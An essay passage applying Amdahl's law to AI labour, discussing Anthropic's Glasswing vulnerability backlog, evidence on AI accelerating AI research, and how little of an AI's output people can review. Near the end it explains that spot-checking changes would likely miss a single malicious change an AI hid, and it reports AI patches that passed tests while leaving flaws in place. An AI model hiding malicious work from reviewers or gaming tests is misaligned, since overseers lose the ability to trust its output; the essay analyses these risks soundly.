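AI labour helps much less when people still have to do part of the work. Suppose people must do a share h of a job and an AI does the rest k times faster than they would. Call the time people would need for the whole job 1. Their own part still takes h, and the AI's part takes (1 − h)/k, so if one part follows the other, the speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If people must do a tenth of the work and an AI does the rest 100 times faster than they would, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, which makes it about nine times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times faster, because people would still need a tenth of the original time.

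| Share people must do | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors. Once an AI is fast, making it faster hardly helps. With the human share h at 10 percent and the AI's speed k at 100, doubling k raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving h raises it to 16.8.

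People also have to spend time checking the AI's work. Suppose checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand. In the example with h = 0.1, checking then adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of the original time, and the speed-up falls from 9.2 to about 3.5. So the power people get from AI labour, like their ability to use an AI's ideas, depends on how much easier it is to check the work than to do it themselves.

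With machine-checked proofs, a computer does nearly all of the checking. People mostly have to write the specification, and in the 123 libraries they had already written the tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to reduce the human share further. People define once how to generate the specification for a whole family of tasks, so their work doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification on one such family, translating proofs from Rocq into Lean. By the formula, people did at most 1/350 of the original work, or about 0.3 percent.

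That family is unusually easy to specify, because a translation should mean the same as the original. For most other programs, people have to decide what the code should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs now take less work to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but Buzzard's experience with AI-written mathematics suggests the same.

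### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Computer security shows what happens when AI speeds up one step and people remain responsible for the others. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which its Mythos model looks for security flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. In November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic or its partners had reported to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software.

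Most of the AI's findings had not even got that far. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the figures for May, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
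| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |

The firms more than tripled the number they had reviewed, but the backlog grew by half. At their average pace over those months, about 27 a day, they would need more than three years to review the rest, even if Claude found nothing new.

The count of 217 fixes understates the progress, though. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) itself counts 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Some of the waiting reports are duplicates. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its dashboard that maintainers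 are receiving more reports than before, and says it considers their workload when it contacts them.

The formula explains why a much faster search may not produce many more repairs. If finding a flaw used to be half the work of dealing with it, and people still do the other half, they can deal with flaws at most twice as fast. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), about a project to repair open-source software with AI's help, calls finding the bugs "now the easy part".

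AI can also write repairs, but people have to check those too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two models repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every known line of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their repairs passed the tests but left the cause of the problem in place. Six flaws is a small sample, and newer models have come out since, but these results are a good reason not to let an AI clear the backlog unsupervised.

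### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Christiano's argument depends on AI speeding up research as well as repairs, and the evidence from the AI companies is mixed. In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) cites the company's figures for September. AI made 91.3 percent of code changes, but only 11.9 percent of proposed changes were "fully autonomous", meaning people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88 percent, people still had to steer the AI, correct it or rewrite parts themselves.

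The 88 percent is a share of changes, not of time, so it can't be used in the formula as the human share, which would limit the speed-up to 1.14. A programmer who gives an AI four short instructions may finish in ten minutes what used to take a day, and that change still counts among the 88 percent. The formula is also of little use for research in which everybody is waiting for chips to finish a training run.

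On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not that it works alone. This is compatible with people steering most changes, but harder to reconcile with "no significant acceleration", unless things changed a lot in two months or he was counting help that improved the models without speeding up the research.

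There is stronger evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

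If the estimate is about right, Anthropic may have reached the point at which Christiano expected AI to speed up alignment research greatly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But METR measured progress in the models' capabilities. Alignment research may have sped up much less, because it has fewer clear tests of success and so people probably have to do more of it themselves.

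### When rivals and attackers have the same labour

Cheap labour is less of an advantage if everyone has it. Suppose people need 20 years to learn how to control a superintelligence, and somebody will build one in 10. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, learning to control it takes four years and building it takes two, so the superintelligence still comes first. The speed-up has also made things worse, because a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would have been ready in time without it and now comes a year late.

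If alignment research needs more human judgement than the dangerous research, the gap widens. If an AI works 100 times faster than humans, but humans still do 10 percent of the dangerous research and 30 percent of the alignment research, the dangerous research takes about 13 months and the alignment research about six years.

In reply, Christiano points out that AI speeds up both kinds of research, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement quickly leading to disaster while alignment research stands still. This is a good point about how fast things go wrong, but it is only partly reassuring, because alignment research still has to catch up. Companies or governments could deliberately give alignment research a larger share of the AI labour, or hold back the other research, but people would have to agree to do so, and AI labour doesn't make that agreement any easier.

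Defenders have a better answer in computer security, where some work helps them much more than it helps attackers. An attacker who finds one flaw can often get in, so a defender who repairs 99 out of 100 may have gained little. But if a program is proved to have no memory errors, a million more attackers can't find one, provided the proof's assumptions hold on the real machine. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes this case for proving software secure instead of racing to repair it. Attackers would then look for weaknesses the proofs don't cover, such as an employee who can be talked into giving away a password.

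### Whether more of the same can be decisive

Yudkowsky could accept everything about the 123 libraries and still answer that a million such projects would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In terms of the four sets, AI labour would let people carry out more plans, but none of those plans would be enough to end the danger.

This objection is reasonable for any one project but weaker against many projects together, because the effect of repeated work isn't always proportional to the amount. Vaccinating a tenth of a country mostly protects the people who get the vaccine, but vaccinating nearly everyone can stop an epidemic. Similarly, a hostile AI would still have plenty of libraries to attack if only a few were secured, but it might have too few computers to grow quickly if almost all important software were.

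Nobody has shown how much of this work would be enough. Securing software also wouldn't stop a company from building a dangerous system on its own computers. To prevent that, Christiano relies on faster alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger. Demonstrations seem the most promising of these for plans that people already understand. If governments won't sign a treaty because they doubt the danger, a thousand well-run experiments that anyone can repeat might change their minds, and each would be easy to check.

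Christiano argues that this could greatly reduce the risk from AI, not that it would end the danger for good. His aim is more modest than Yudkowsky's and much easier to reach by doing more of what already works. Whether that reduction is enough depends mainly on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

### Work that nobody has time to check

If AI produces more than people can review, they have to leave most of it unused or approve it on trust. Anthropic's scanner for open-source software, launched in October, moves the job of confirming flaws to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, judged 19 of the first 34 published reports not to be vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. The firms that review Claude's findings for Anthropic had confirmed 94 percent of those they checked.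 The curl maintainers may use a stricter standard, but a busy maintainer who had trusted the 94 percent figure would have wasted a lot of time on these reports.

Approving work without checking all of it is much riskier when the AI may be hiding something. Suppose people read a random 500 of 10,000 changes to a program. If 1 percent of the changes contain honest mistakes, they have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them, so they will almost certainly know to look further. If only one change is malicious, they have a 95 percent chance of missing it.

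There are two ways round this. People can limit themselves to as much of the AI's work as they can check, as most of them do when they read a coding assistant's changes one by one, but they then get only the modest speed-ups in the upper rows of the table. Or they can give the AI work that a computer can check. Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that he would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Speed is then no threat to safety, but people can ask only for what they can specify. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles warns that software with such a proof can still have bugs, because the proof covers only what people specified.

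AI critics could help people check the work they don't have time to check themselves, as long as the critics are honest and good enough. But a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip this step and read less carefully.

### Can speed be separated from insight?

Fast work of a familiar kind will produce new ideas if there is enough of it. This matters for Christiano's argument, which is attractive partly because such work seems safer than strange new ideas. Suppose one idea in a million solves a certain problem. A laboratory that can test 100 ideas a year would need 10,000 years on average to find one, whereas 10,000 AI agents that each test 1,000 ideas a year would find about ten in a year. Nobody could tell from the results alone whether the agents had unusual insight or had just tested a lot of ideas.

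Yudkowsky allowed for this in his dialogue with Ngo. He thought an AI without any deep understanding of mathematics might prove a theorem only slightly beyond people's reach through "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search", but he didn't think the same would work for alignment. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem suggest he was right about mathematics, at least in that large searches can do what people could not. However, nobody outside OpenAI can easily say how much insight each agent needed.

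Yudkowsky's example of a textbook from the future makes it hard to separate speed from new ideas. People would write that book themselves in a hundred years, so in one sense it only saves them time. An AI that did research 100 times faster than people could write it unaided in a year. If people did 10 percent of the work, the book would take about 11 years, and if they did 1 percent, about two. Yudkowsky thinks people may have between three months and two years, so speed could supply the missing ideas only if people did almost none of the work, including the checking. Experiments that take a fixed time to run would slow the work further.

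A larger search does not make the ideas that people approve more reliable. A search ten times as large finds about ten times as many good ideas, but also ten times as many bad ones that get past the people checking them.
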